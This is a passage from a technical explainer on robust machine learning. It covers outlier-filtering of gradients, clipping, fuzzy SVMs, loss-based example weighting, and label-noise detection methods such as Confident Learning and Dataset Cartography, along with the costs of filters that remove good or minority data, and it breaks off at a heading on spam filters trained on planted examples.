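| 2 | 1.2 | good | 0, 1.0, 1.2 | 0 | skip |
| 3 | 0.9 | good | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.8 | update |
| 4 | 1.1 | good | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 2.0 | update |
| 5 | 30 | bad | 1.1, 1.2, 30 | 2.2 | skip |
| 6 | 1.3 | good | 1.2, 1.3, 30 | 2.4 | update |
| 7 | 2.8 | good | 1.3, 2.8, 30 | 2.6 | skip |
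| 8 | 25 | bad | 2.8, 25, 30 | 5.6 | skip |

The filter skips both bad rounds, but it also skips three good ones. It always skips the first k rounds with nonzero gradients, because the list still contains a zero. Round 7 is a false positive, but its gradient raises the threshold, so a later gradient of the same size would pass.

The choice of k matters a great deal. With k = 1, the list has two entries. By round 8 they are 25 and 30, the threshold is 50, and masking again lets the second bad gradient through.

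One large gradient can slow learning long after it appears, because many algorithms set their step size from all the gradients so far. Van Erven and colleagues use the rule ηₜ = D/√(2 Σ‖gₛ‖²), where the sum runs over all rounds up to t. Without a filter, the step size after round 4 would be 0.33D. The gradient of 30 would cut it to 0.024D, about a fourteenth of that. Learning would stay slow because the sum never shrinks.

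### Robust regret and its price

Regret is the standard measure of online learning. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters w* chosen in hindsight. Outliers make it useless, because a single corrupted round can add any amount. Van Erven and colleagues therefore count only the set S of good rounds and call the result robust regret:

R(w*, S) = Σ over t in S of (fₜ(wₜ) − fₜ(w*)).

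Let G be the largest gradient norm among the good rounds. With the filter, robust regret is at most 4DG(k + 1) plus the learning algorithm's ordinary regret on gradients of norm at most 2G.

One of the two sources of extra loss is outliers that pass the filter. The list has k + 1 entries and there are at most k outliers, so after the opening rounds at least one entry comes from a good round. The smallest entry is then at most G, and the filter blocks any gradient longer than 2G. Up to k outliers may still pass, and each adds at most 2DG to the loss.

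The other term in the bound comes from good rounds that the filter skips. At most k + 1 of them can have norms between G/2 and G, because after that many the list holds only norms above G/2 and the threshold is above G. By the same reasoning, at most k + 1 skipped rounds have norms between G/4 and G/2, and so on. Together they add at most (k + 1)DG(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2DG(k + 1). The factor of two in step 3 makes this sum converge. Without it, the filter would skip every round in a run of good gradients whose norms grew by 1% a round.

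For gradient descent with the step size above, the whole bound is 2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2). Dividing by T gives the average cost per round, in units of DG:

| Rounds | Average cost if 1% are outliers | Average cost if √T are outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.042 | 0.0061 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.040 | 0.0006 |

The bound goes to zero only if the outliers' share of the data does, so it stops improving if that share is fixed. About √T outliers increase the usual regret by at most a constant factor. For strongly convex losses, which curve upward in every direction, this holds for only about log T outliers.

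No online algorithm can avoid robust regret proportional to k. The proof uses one parameter and losses that push it up or down with equal force, with a fair coin deciding each direction. In the first k rounds, an adversary tosses another coin to declare either the upward or the downward pushes outliers. All the gradients have norm G, so the algorithm can't tell from the data which pushes are good. For any algorithm, the expected robust regret is at least DGk/4.

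A narrower definition of an outlier avoids this limit. This definition assumes that the gradients come independently from one distribution, and it counts a gradient as an outlier if its norm is above that distribution's p-quantile, for example in the largest 1%. A second filter from van Erven and colleagues estimates the quantile from past rounds and passes only gradients safely below it. Its extra loss over T rounds grows roughly as √(T ln T), even though the outliers are a constant share of the rounds. The filter is stricter in early rounds. With p = 0.99 and T = 10,000, its formula puts the threshold at about the 87th percentile in round 100 and the 96th in round 1,000. However, the definition counts a wrongly labeled example as good data if its gradient is of ordinary size.

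### Clipping and whole-batch skips

Some algorithms shorten a large gradient instead of skipping it. Clipping at a limit h multiplies the gradient g by a weight that depends on its norm, min(1, h/‖g‖). With h = 2, the gradient with norm 30 gets a weight of 0.067 and still moves the model as far as the longest good gradient could.

Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, use clipping for models whose parameters are not confined to a bounded region, as is usually the case in practice. They ran a standard algorithm for 400 rounds on the loss |w − 1| and reversed the sign of 20 gradients, which made the parameter move away from 1 exponentially fast. A reversed gradient has the same norm as the original, so neither skipping nor clipping by norm would have changed it. Their algorithm adds a penalty that grows as the parameters move far out. The added loss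 is again proportional to k, and they prove a matching lower bound.

Large language-model runs usually apply such rules to a whole batch. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run that clipped gradients at a norm of 1 and skipped five steps whenever the norm before clipping exceeded 5. That happened twice in about 81,000 steps, at norms of 5.78 and 6.88. Each step covered roughly 4.7 million tokens, so one wrong document would barely change the batch's norm. This type of rule protects the run from instability but does very little to clean the data. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) notes that a group of models trained with a similar rule skipped different steps, so they did not all learn from exactly the same data.

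### Fuzzy SVMs

Weighting suspect examples is older than deep learning. An ordinary SVM classifier looks for a boundary with a wide margin between two classes and charges each point C times its slack ξᵢ, here measured from the margin. The fuzzy SVM gives each point a membership sᵢ between 0 and 1, which says how far to trust it, and solves

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ sᵢξᵢ
subject to yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

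Here zᵢ is the mapped point and yᵢ is its class, +1 or −1. In the dual problem, the membership sᵢ lowers the cap on the point's multiplier from C to sᵢC, as in the weighted one-class SVM. A point with sᵢ = 0 has no effect on the classifier.

The original 2002 fuzzy support vector machine left users to choose the memberships. *Training Algorithms for Fuzzy Support Vector Machines with Noisy Data* (Lin and Wang, 2003) gives two ways to set them automatically. The first compares a point's total similarity to its own class with its total similarity to the other class. The second counts how many of the point's k nearest neighbours share its label. If this count, nᵢ, is above k/2, the membership is 1. Otherwise the membership falls linearly with nᵢ, to a minimum of σ when no neighbours share the label. With k = 32 and σ = 0.1, a point with four agreeing neighbours gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/16, or 0.325.

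Because this count uses labels, it would work on the pear labeled as an apple in the fruit table. It fails on concentrated noise, because a wrong example gets a membership of 1 if more than half of its neighbours carry the same wrong label.

Lin and Wang tested both rules on 13 datasets with 100 train-test splits each. The similarity rule lowered the test error on nine and the neighbour rule on five. Most gains were small:

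| Dataset | Training error, SVM | Test error, SVM | Similarity rule | Neighbour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 6.7% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| Heart | 12.8% | 16.0% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| Twonorm | 0.4% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Titanic | 19.6% | 22.4% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Flare Solar | 32.6% | 32.4% | 32.4% | 32.4% |

Lin and Wang conclude that fuzzy SVMs do well where the ordinary SVM has a high training error, which they take as a sign of noise. However, fuzzy SVMs barely improved the results on the two datasets with the highest training error. Lin and Wang also chose the settings by test error on five of the splits they later averaged, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should.

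### Weights that follow the loss

In a neural network, the loss itself can set the weight. Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, start from robust losses, which replace each loss r with σ(r), a curve that follows r when r is small and flattens as r grows. They show that minimizing the sum of σ(fᵢ) amounts to minimizing a weighted loss in which each weight is the slope σ′(fᵢ). Two of their examples are:

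- The truncated loss, min(r, c), has a slope of 1 below c and 0 above it, which is hard skipping.
- The Geman–McClure loss, cr/(c + r), has a slope of 1/(1 + r/c)², which falls smoothly.

Their algorithm alternates between training steps and updates of the weights. Every few steps it also resets c so that the average weight equals ζ, the share of good examples that the user expects. Take ten made-up examples with losses of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.30 and 0.40, of which the last two are bad:

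| Rule | Expected good share ζ | Weight at loss 0.06 (good) | Weight at 0.30 (bad) | Weight at 0.40 (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Geman–McClure | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Geman–McClure | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

If the user estimates the share of good examples correctly, truncation drops every bad example here and keeps every good one, while the soft rule leaves the bad examples at least a third of their influence. If the estimate is too low, truncation drops a good example, and the soft rule only reduces its weight.

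Talak and colleagues tested three versions on linear regression, on the image dataset CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels, and on reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs with corrupted pixels. All three beat standard training. The truncated loss did best in the scene test, producing usable images even with 80% of pixels corrupted. These results do not contradict the lower bound of van Erven and colleagues, because the noise was random and the errors were therefore scattered. Even when 80% of CIFAR-10's labels are redrawn evenly, the correct label is still the most common one in each class. The convergence theorem of Talak and colleagues allows arbitrary outliers, but it holds only while the parameters stay in a region where the weighted effect of the outliers is limited, and it does not give the share of outliers the method can withstand.

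*LEARN* (Barik, Krishna and Tan, 2024) applies a similar loss to online learning. It gives a point with loss f the weight exp(−f/a)/(b + exp(−f/a)). For a = 1 and b = 0.1, the weight is 0.91 at zero loss, 0.33 at a loss of 3 and 0.06 at 5. Unlike the gradient filter, the algorithm does not need to know the number of outliers, k, but its regret still grows in proportion to k.

### SONAR, a one-class SVM on a stream

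A one-class SVM could supply the outlier score as examples arrive, but the version that runs before training needs similarities between all pairs of points. Suk and Kpotufe (2025), in *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees*, remove that need. Their algorithm, SONAR, turns each point into a vector X of fixed length whose inner products approximate the Gaussian kernel. It stores only a vector w and an offset ρ. At step t it sets Z = 1 if w·X ≤ ρ, which flags the point, and Z = 0 otherwise. Then it updates

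w ← w − (1/t)(w − ZX)
ρ ← ρ − (1/t)(ρ − λ + Z),

where λ plays the part of ν. Suk and Kpotufe add ρ²/2 to the objective, which makes it strongly convex and gives the updates a provable rate of convergence.

SONAR's main guarantee limits false alarms. If the points come independently from one distribution of normal data, and ρ is lowered by a small fraction ε, then after enough steps the chance of flagging a normal point is below λ with high probability. The number of steps T may have to be large, because T/log T must exceed a constant times 1/(ελ)², and 1/(ελ)² is 40,000 for λ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. SONAR's boundary also provably lies at least about as far from the origin as the standard one, which leaves less room for outliers inside it. SONARC, a further version, runs several copies that restart on different schedules. It starts over when the copies' results differ too much, a sign that the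 normal data have changed.

Suk and Kpotufe built SONAR to spot unusual network traffic from smart devices, and its guarantees don't cover cleaning a contaminated training set. Expanding its update rule from the first step shows that w is the sum of all flagged points divided by t, and ρ is λ minus the share of points flagged so far. Planted outliers would therefore shape the boundary, as they do in the standard one-class SVM.

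### When the score is wrong

Hard skipping can make its mistakes permanent. A good example with a high loss gets a weight of 0, so the model never learns from it, its loss stays high, and the filter skips it again. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports this on DermaMNIST, a skin image dataset, with 20% wrong labels. A method that trains only on small-loss examples discarded every correctly labeled image of two rare classes early in training and ended with zero accuracy on both. A soft weight would have left those images some influence, and their weights would have risen as their losses fell.

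Skipped data can still be used later. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes training the language model Ling with a system that skips the update when the loss spikes suddenly, then mixes the same data into later batches at random. Reusing the data makes sense because the paper attributes the spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state, so the data itself may be good.

Soft weights can also lose their effect as training continues. A network large enough to fit every training example can bring every loss close to zero, so the same solution nearly minimizes the weighted loss for any set of positive weights. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights changed deep networks early in training but mattered less and less over later epochs (passes through the data). L2 regularization and batch normalization restored part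 of the effect, but dropout did not.

Weights that depend on the loss could do even worse than the fixed weights in those experiments. Once a network has memorized a wrong label, the loss on that example is tiny, and the Geman–McClure rule above would raise its weight from 0.41 to 0.96. This doesn't happen to an example with a weight of 0, because the network never trains on it. Hard skipping is therefore better when the score cleanly separates good examples from bad ones, and soft weights are better when many good examples are merely difficult.

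### Before the model can tell good from bad

Both methods depend on a model that has already learned something. For example, a two-class classifier with the logistic loss has a loss of −ln p on each example, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. When all parameters are zero, p is ½ for every example, correctly labeled or not, so every loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Gradient norms don't help either, since each equals (1 − p)‖x‖, which at this point depends only on the size of the input.

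Early in training, the losses of correctly labeled and mislabeled examples separate. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves, for a simplified network and inputs of very high dimension, that at a certain early step every correctly labeled example has a loss of at most ln 2 and every mislabeled one has a loss of at least ln 2. With more training, the network starts to fit the wrong labels too, and the gap closes.

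Most loss-based filters therefore begin with a warm-up of a few epochs on all the data. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) found 15 to 20 epochs best for its method, because a shorter warm-up gave unstable predictions and a longer one let the model memorize errors. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) expected the same trade-off but found that warm-up length made little difference on two noisy image datasets, so the best length probably depends on the data and the method.

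The gradient filter of van Erven and colleagues instead skips the first k rounds with nonzero gradients. Skipping them loses at most k good examples and admits no bad ones, whereas a warm-up trains on every example, including the bad ones. This discards little data when k is a tiny share of the rounds, but if 20% of the labels may be wrong, it would mean skipping the first fifth of the data.

Another method uses a small set of checked examples and gives more weight to training examples whose updates reduce the loss on that set. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* notes that weights learned from trusted data typically do better than rules of thumb, but they require clean labels.

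## Cleaning mislabelled data without losing good data

Few teams have checked labels, so most methods for cleaning mislabelled data train a model on the suspect labels and look for examples where its predictions differ from those labels. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, tested two such methods, Confident Learning and Dataset Cartography, on three Russian text datasets. They fine-tuned RuBERT, a 12-layer language model pretrained on Russian, to classify short texts.

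### Confident Learning

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers for 40 epochs on sets with 8% to 58% wrong labels. By the end, the models had memorised the errors, and their predictions differed from the given labels on less than 2% of the examples. Confident Learning therefore scores each example only with a model that has never trained on it:

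1. Split the training set into parts, called folds. Shevchenko and Bruches used four. Train a model on three folds, let it predict class probabilities for the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction.
2. Compute a threshold for each class k. This is the average probability of class k over all the examples that carry the label k.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability exceeds their threshold, and take the most probable of these as the likely true class. Count the examples for each pair of given label and likely class. The resulting table is the confident joint.
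4. Scale each row of the table up to the number of examples with that label. The cells where label and likely class differ now estimate how many labels are wrong.
5. Remove that many examples.

Suppose 100 examples carry the label "apple", and the thresholds are 0.8 for apples and 0.7 for pears. An example with a pear probability of 0.75 counts as a likely pear, but one with a pear probability of 0.6 counts as neither, even though the model rates pear as more likely than apple. If 60 examples count as apples, 6 as pears and 34 as neither, scaling 60 and 6 up to a total of 100 gives about 91 and 9. The method then removes nine examples, although only six passed the pear threshold.

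*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes two ways to pick the nine examples. One takes those with the lowest probability for their given label, and the other takes those where another class's probability exceeds the given label's by the most. With two classes, both rules pick the same examples.

The thresholds let the method adjust to classes that are difficult for the model, but the folds don't protect it against concentrated noise. For example, a random split puts poodles labelled as cats in all four folds. Each model learns the mistake from three folds, so its predictions match the wrong labels in the fourth.

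### Dataset Cartography

Dataset Cartography trains a single model on the whole set and follows each example over time:

1. After every epoch, record the probability that the model gives to each example's label. Shevchenko and Bruches trained for ten epochs.
2. Compute the mean of the ten probabilities, called the confidence, and their standard deviation, called the variability.
3. Sort the examples into three regions. Those with high variability are ambiguous, those with low variability and high confidence are easy to learn, and those with low variability and low confidence are hard to learn. Label errors should mostly lie in the hard-to-learn region.
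4. Remove the suspects. Shevchenko and Bruches ranked all examples by confidence, found the point where the curve bends most sharply, and removed everything below it.

Averaging a label's probability over epochs preserves information that the final model has lost. For example, a wrong label might have probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95 over ten epochs. Its confidence, the average of these, is 0.5. A correct label that starts at 0.7 and 0.9 and then stays at 0.95 has a confidence of 0.92, although both labels have a probability of 0.95 after the last epoch.

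Step 4 ignores the regions from step 3. On the largest of the three corpora, the cutoff was 0.94, so the filter would have removed the correct example above. The filter removed 4,558 examples there, but only 633 examples lay in the hard-to-learn region, where the method is supposed to find errors. At least 3,900 of the removed examples were therefore outside that region.

With Shevchenko and Bruches's settings, Dataset Cartography takes about as much compute as the four-model method, although they say it takes less because it trains only one model. The single model makes ten passes over the data. The four models each train for three epochs on three quarters of the data, which adds up to nine passes.

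### What the filters did to three corpora

The first corpus contains forum messages with five emotion labels. The second, RuCoLA, has sentences that annotators marked as acceptable or unacceptable Russian. The third, TERRa, has pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second. Shevchenko and Bruches scored each classifier by the macro F1 of its predictions, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each class, averaged over the classes. As a control for every filter, they also removed the same number of examples at random and retrained.

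| Corpus (training examples) | Method | Removed | F1, all data | F1, filtered | F1, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (49,123) | Confident Learning | 1,841 (3.8%) | 0.9353 | 0.9320 | 0.9325 |
| Emotion | Dataset Cartography | 4,558 (9.3%) | 0.9353 | 0.9260 | 0.9237 |
| RuCoLA (8,524) | Confident Learning | 1,567 (18.4%) | 0.6635 | 0.6262 | 0.6096 |
| RuCoLA | Dataset Cartography | 1,234 (14.5%) | 0.6635 | 0.6438 | 0.6297 |
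| TERRa (2,337) | Confident Learning | 829 (35.5%) | 0.6444 | 0.6578 | 0.5230 |
| TERRa | Dataset Cartography | 256 (11.0%) | 0.6444 | 0.6441 | 0.5851 |

Filtering beat training on all the data in one of six tries, when Confident Learning deleted over a third of TERRa's training examples. The gain of 0.0134 amounts to roughly four more correct answers on a test set of about 290 examples, and it comes from a single run.

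The random-removal control matters because filtering shrinks the training set as well as removing some bad labels. On RuCoLA, Confident Learning lowered F1 by 0.037 and random removal lowered it by 0.054, so the filter's choices were better than chance, and the loss came from having less data. This comparison shows whether a filter identifies bad labels better than chance, which Çatak's one-class SVM experiment left open. Someone deciding whether to filter at all should also compare the result with training on all the data.

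In the table, both methods beat random removal on every corpus, except that Confident Learning scored 0.0005 below the control on the emotion corpus, which is effectively a tie. The abstract leaves out this exception and says that both methods won on every corpus.

Even a clear win over random removal doesn't show that the removed labels were wrong. Shevchenko and Bruches acknowledge that they did not check any by hand. They take the 35% flagged on TERRa as a sign of heavy annotation noise, but a weak model could produce a similar figure. RuBERT's F1 on this two-class task is 0.64, so it is wrong on roughly a third of the examples and would disagree with about that share of the labels even if all of them were correct. The flagged share also falls as the corpora grow and the models improve. The test examples come from the same corpus as the training examples, so if a third of TERRa's labels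 are wrong, the test scores are unreliable too.

On RuCoLA, 82% of the examples Confident Learning removed and 94% of those Dataset Cartography removed came from the smaller class, "unacceptable". Random removal keeps the classes roughly in proportion, which casts further doubt on comparing it with these filters. A stricter control would randomly delete as many examples from each class as the filter did.

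The evidence is much stronger when the label errors are known. Li and colleagues tested their own detector in 22 settings where the true labels were available. Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22, by 11.5 points on average, while removing the same number of random examples did not.

### The price of each removal

Suppose 800 of the 10,000 examples in a training set are mislabelled, and a filter with 75% recall also flags 5% of the good examples. The filter removes 600 mislabelled examples and 460 good ones, so its precision is 57%. Of the 8,940 examples left, 200 are mislabelled, so the noise rate has fallen from 8% to 2.2%.

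If only 1% of the labels are wrong, the same filter removes 75 of the 100 bad examples and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Noise falls from 1% to about 0.27%, but the filter discards 6.6 good examples for every bad one.

In general, with a noise rate p, recall R and false-positive rate F, the number of good examples lost per bad example removed is

F(1 − p)/(Rp).

This filter deletes as many good examples as bad ones when the noise rate p is 6.25%, and more good than bad below that rate. Li and colleagues found that on datasets with clean labels, Confident Learning flagged 4.6% of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 0.3% of CIFAR-10, which has ten. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.3% of good examples, it would lose about 30 of them in the 1% case.

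For the same reason, the share of examples a filter flags is a poor estimate of the noise rate. The filter above flags 10.6% of the set when 8% is mislabelled, and 5.7% when 1% is.

Noise rates also differ between classes in the same dataset. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 pages of a widely used collection of scanned documents and found that about 10.5% had wrong labels. The rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. If a filter had 75% recall and a 5% false positive rate in both classes, 87% of the letters it flagged would be mislabelled, compared with 19% of the résumés, so it would make sense to filter the letters but not the résumés.

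Down-weighting softens the trade. If the flagged examples in the 8% case stay in training with a weight of 0.2, the totals change as follows:

| Treatment of flagged examples | Total weight of good examples | Total weight of bad examples | Noise by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep at full weight | 9,200 | 800 | 8.0% |
| Give weight 0.2 | 8,832 | 320 | 3.5% |
| Remove | 8,740 | 200 | 2.2% |

The lower weight recovers 92 examples' worth of good data, a fifth of what was lost, but lets in 120 examples' worth of bad data. That is a poor tradeoff if the good examples are interchangeable, but a better one if some of them are rare.

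### False positives in a small group

A false-positive rate is an average, so it can be low even when the filter removes much of one small group. Suppose 300 of the 9,200 good examples belong to such a group, such as photographs of a rare breed. If the 460 false positives fall evenly, the group loses 15 examples. If the filter instead flags 60% of the group, it removes 180 of them, and the overall rate stays at 5% if it flags 3.1% of the other good examples. The group's share of the good data then falls from 3.3% to 1.4%, although precision, recall and the remaining noise are the same as when the false positives fall evenly. Giving flagged examples a weight of 0.2 instead of removing them would leave the group with a total weight of 156 instead of 120.

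The web corpus C4 excludes every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared C4 with a version made without this filter, using a classifier that estimates a text's dialect. The filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Much of the removed text was harmless. Only about 31% of a sample of excluded documents fell into mainly sexual clusters, and others dealt with medicine, science or law.

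The case shows the harm that uneven false positives can do, but not a flaw in any particular outlier score, because the filter was a word list. The 42% may also not hold for genuine writing in the dialect. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked speakers of African American Language to check texts that the dialect classifier had assigned to their dialect. They found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the texts, depending on the classifier's confidence, and many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names.

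Filters that use trained models have a similar bias. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of these filters, which screen for language, toxicity or quality, on web texts. Thirteen were less likely to keep texts in African American Language than texts in White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as an example of good writing.

Human reviewers often disagree with such filters. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged 500 web sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what four pretraining filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure is not an error rate for a whole corpus. A list of sexual terms flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people, while a list of slurs flagged the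 cisgender group's sentences slightly more often.

In hospital records, the unusual cases may be the sickest patients. In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested filters on intensive-care data, including a type that deletes a patient's whole record if too many measurements are missing. They argue that such gaps often come from transfers, procedures or severe illness, so the filter shifts the data towards more stable patients. The effect on predicting deaths was mixed. They describe these filters as harmful overall, but one raised macro F1, apparently because it left the two classes further apart and so made the task easier.

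In the same study, the highest heart rate in the raw data was 9,999,999 beats per minute. A rule that accepted only values from 1 to 600 removed only 507 of about 1.16 million entries and cut the standard deviation from 9,291 to 24. The upper limit keeps the extreme rates that occur in fibrillation. Unlike an outlier score, which measures only whether a value is unusual, this rule tests whether it is possible.

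### Hard examples and wrong labels

A model may give the label "dog" the same low probability for a photograph of a rare dog breed, where the label is correct, and a photograph of a cat, where it is wrong. If that probability p is 0.1, the loss, −ln p, is 2.3 for both. The loss doesn't indicate why the probability is low, so a filter based only on the loss must keep both photographs or discard both.

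Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GAMR*, argue that every method that selects examples by loss or confidence alone has trouble telling hard examples from mislabelled ones. Their method creates artificial points in the gaps between classes and trains the network to recognise them as foreign, which draws each class into a tighter cluster in the network's internal representation. Hard examples should then end up nearer to their own class than mislabelled ones do. The researchers report better accuracy than earlier methods on several image benchmarks, especially when the wrong labels favour particular classes.

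Another approach still uses the loss but trains only on examples in the middle of its range. *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds on a rule that ranks examples from highest to lowest loss, then ignores the top m as probable outliers and the lowest as probable members of the majority group. With ten examples, the rule might train on those ranked second to sixth. This gives more influence to small groups, whose losses tend to be high, but only if the bad examples have even higher losses. If m is too large, the rule also discards examples from the small groups.

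Li and colleagues looked for a signal other than the loss. The gradient of the loss is the product of 1 − p and a direction that depends on the input and the label. As the network memorises a wrong label, p approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks, but the pattern of which parameters it would change remains. Their method, the label-swap audit, works as follows:

1. Compute each example's gradient for the last few layers, take absolute values, and scale them to sum to 1.
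2. Average these patterns over each class.
3. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's pattern, and recompute the pattern as if the example had that label.
4. Flag the example if it fits the new class better than it fitted the old one.

On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10 with human labels, after the network had memorised the label errors, this score had an AUROC of 94% to 96%, compared with 73% to 76% for the loss and similar scores. At the natural cutoff, 94% to 98% of the flagged examples were mislabelled, and 31% to 72% of all mislabelled examples were flagged.

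Most of the labels it missed were difficult ones. On the 100-class version, it caught 54% of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between related classes. So a better signal reduces false positives, but mistakes between similar things remain hard to find, and these are the mistakes people tend to make. Some examples may have no right answer until someone defines one. The original release of RVL-CDIP, the document collection that Larson and Leach reviewed, did not define its categories, so they had to write criteria before they could count errors.

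### Three methods on aerial and satellite images

Researchers can measure precision and recall directly by corrupting clean labels themselves. Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) did this in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification*, using two collections of land images, UCMerced and a 2,700-image sample of EuroSAT. They changed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the training labels, either uniformly or with a preference for certain wrong classes. In the most concentrated version, each class was confused with only a few others. They compared Confident Learning with two other methods, running each of the 24 settings three times.

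Like Dataset Cartography, area under the margin (AUM) tracks each example during training. After each epoch, it takes the network's raw score for the given label and subtracts the highest score for any other class. The average of these margins over training is the example's AUM, and a low or negative value suggests a wrong label. To set the threshold, the method assigns some training examples to an extra, invented class. Their labels are certainly wrong, so their margins provide a reference for wrong labels in this dataset, without requiring an estimate of the noise rate.

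TopoFilter links each example to its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation and, for each class, keeps only the largest connected group. Then it drops any example in that group with too many neighbours of other classes. In this experiment it ran at epoch 10 and every five epochs after that, and the network trained on the remaining examples. TopoFilter can catch a cluster of poodles mislabelled as cats if the cluster lies apart from the real cats, whereas a density-based detector would accept it. But it would also delete a rare type of cat that forms its own small cluster.

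The table gives the number of settings, out of 24, in which each method came first or last:

| Measure | TopoFilter | AUM | Confident Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest precision | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Highest recall | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| Least noise left in the data | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Closest estimate of the noise rate | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Best test accuracy | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Worst test accuracy | 9 | 8 | 7 |

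Confident Learning had the lowest recall in 23 settings, but it best estimated the total amount of noise and least often gave the worst accuracy. TopoFilter was the best at finding bad labels but also the riskiest choice, so the filter that finds the most bad labels may not produce the best model.

All three worked well at low and medium noise. With 10% of the labels wrong, the filtered sets had at most 1.8% noise, and cleaning recovered an average of 2.6 of the 3.7 points of accuracy lost to the noise. The average gain was 11.2 points at 30% noise and 15.5 at 50%.

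At 70% noise the average gain shrank to 4.1 points, for two reasons. With scattered errors, TopoFilter and AUM found most of the bad labels but overestimated the noise, sometimes by more than 20 points. In some runs they left less than 10% of the training set, too little for the network to learn from, much like a one-class SVM with ν set too high. With concentrated errors, the filters sometimes failed to lower the noise rate at all. The right label can then stop being the most common one in its class. For example, if 70% of a class's labels are split evenly between two wrong classes, each gets 35%, against 30% for the right one.

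These results probably overstate how well the methods work. Kröber and colleagues changed labels without regard to what the images showed, so most of the mislabelled examples were ordinary pictures with implausible labels. Human annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous pictures, where Li and colleagues' detector did worst. The comparison also has no random-removal control, though this matters less because the true errors are known.

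### The case for keeping noisy data

The model trained on the emotion corpus did no worse with the suspect labels left in. The newest and strongest evidence for keeping all the data comes from pretraining, where a language model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, so the text itself supplies the label. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of about 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of many sizes on each version, for many lengths of time, and compared the best loss each dataset could reach.

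Filtering helped small models. A 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely to do better on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five.

Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added junk to the training data, either random strings of letters or real pages with their words shuffled. Small models did worse with either kind. With larger models the gap narrowed, and the shuffled pages became useful. A 330-million-parameter model trained on real text plus up to twice as much shuffled text did better than one trained on the real text alone. They suggest that a model can still learn from a shuffled page which words belong together, and that a large model can keep junk and good text apart internally. They prove a simple version of this for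 a linear model learning several unrelated tasks, which can fit them all without interference only if it has enough capacity.

Training on raw text overtakes training on filtered text only after an enormous amount of computation. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before raw text did better, about three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens, and about ten through one of 10 billion. Extrapolating to a 240-trillion-token archive, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without a filter would start to do better at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times more than the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ they estimate for the largest pretraining runs. They expect filtering to remain important until training runs grow that much.

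Tolerating junk text doesn't mean a model will tolerate wrong answers. A shuffled page looks different from normal text after a few words, so a model can learn to treat it differently. On the first word, before any such clue is available, the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage. A mislabelled example often contains no clue that its label is wrong. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach a model of any size the wrong capital. They think Common Crawl is safe mainly because such text is rare in it. In a small check with another language model, pages about astronomy exam questions supported the right answer about 14 times as often as they contradicted it.

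## A spam filter trained on planted examples

A spam filter learns from emails that strangers write, and some of those strangers want it to fail. They can plant training examples chosen to evade the outlier filter, unlike most of the label errors in the previous section, which were accidental. This section calls the program that sorts the mail a "classifier" and the rule that cleans its training data a "filter".

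### Attacks that ignored the filter

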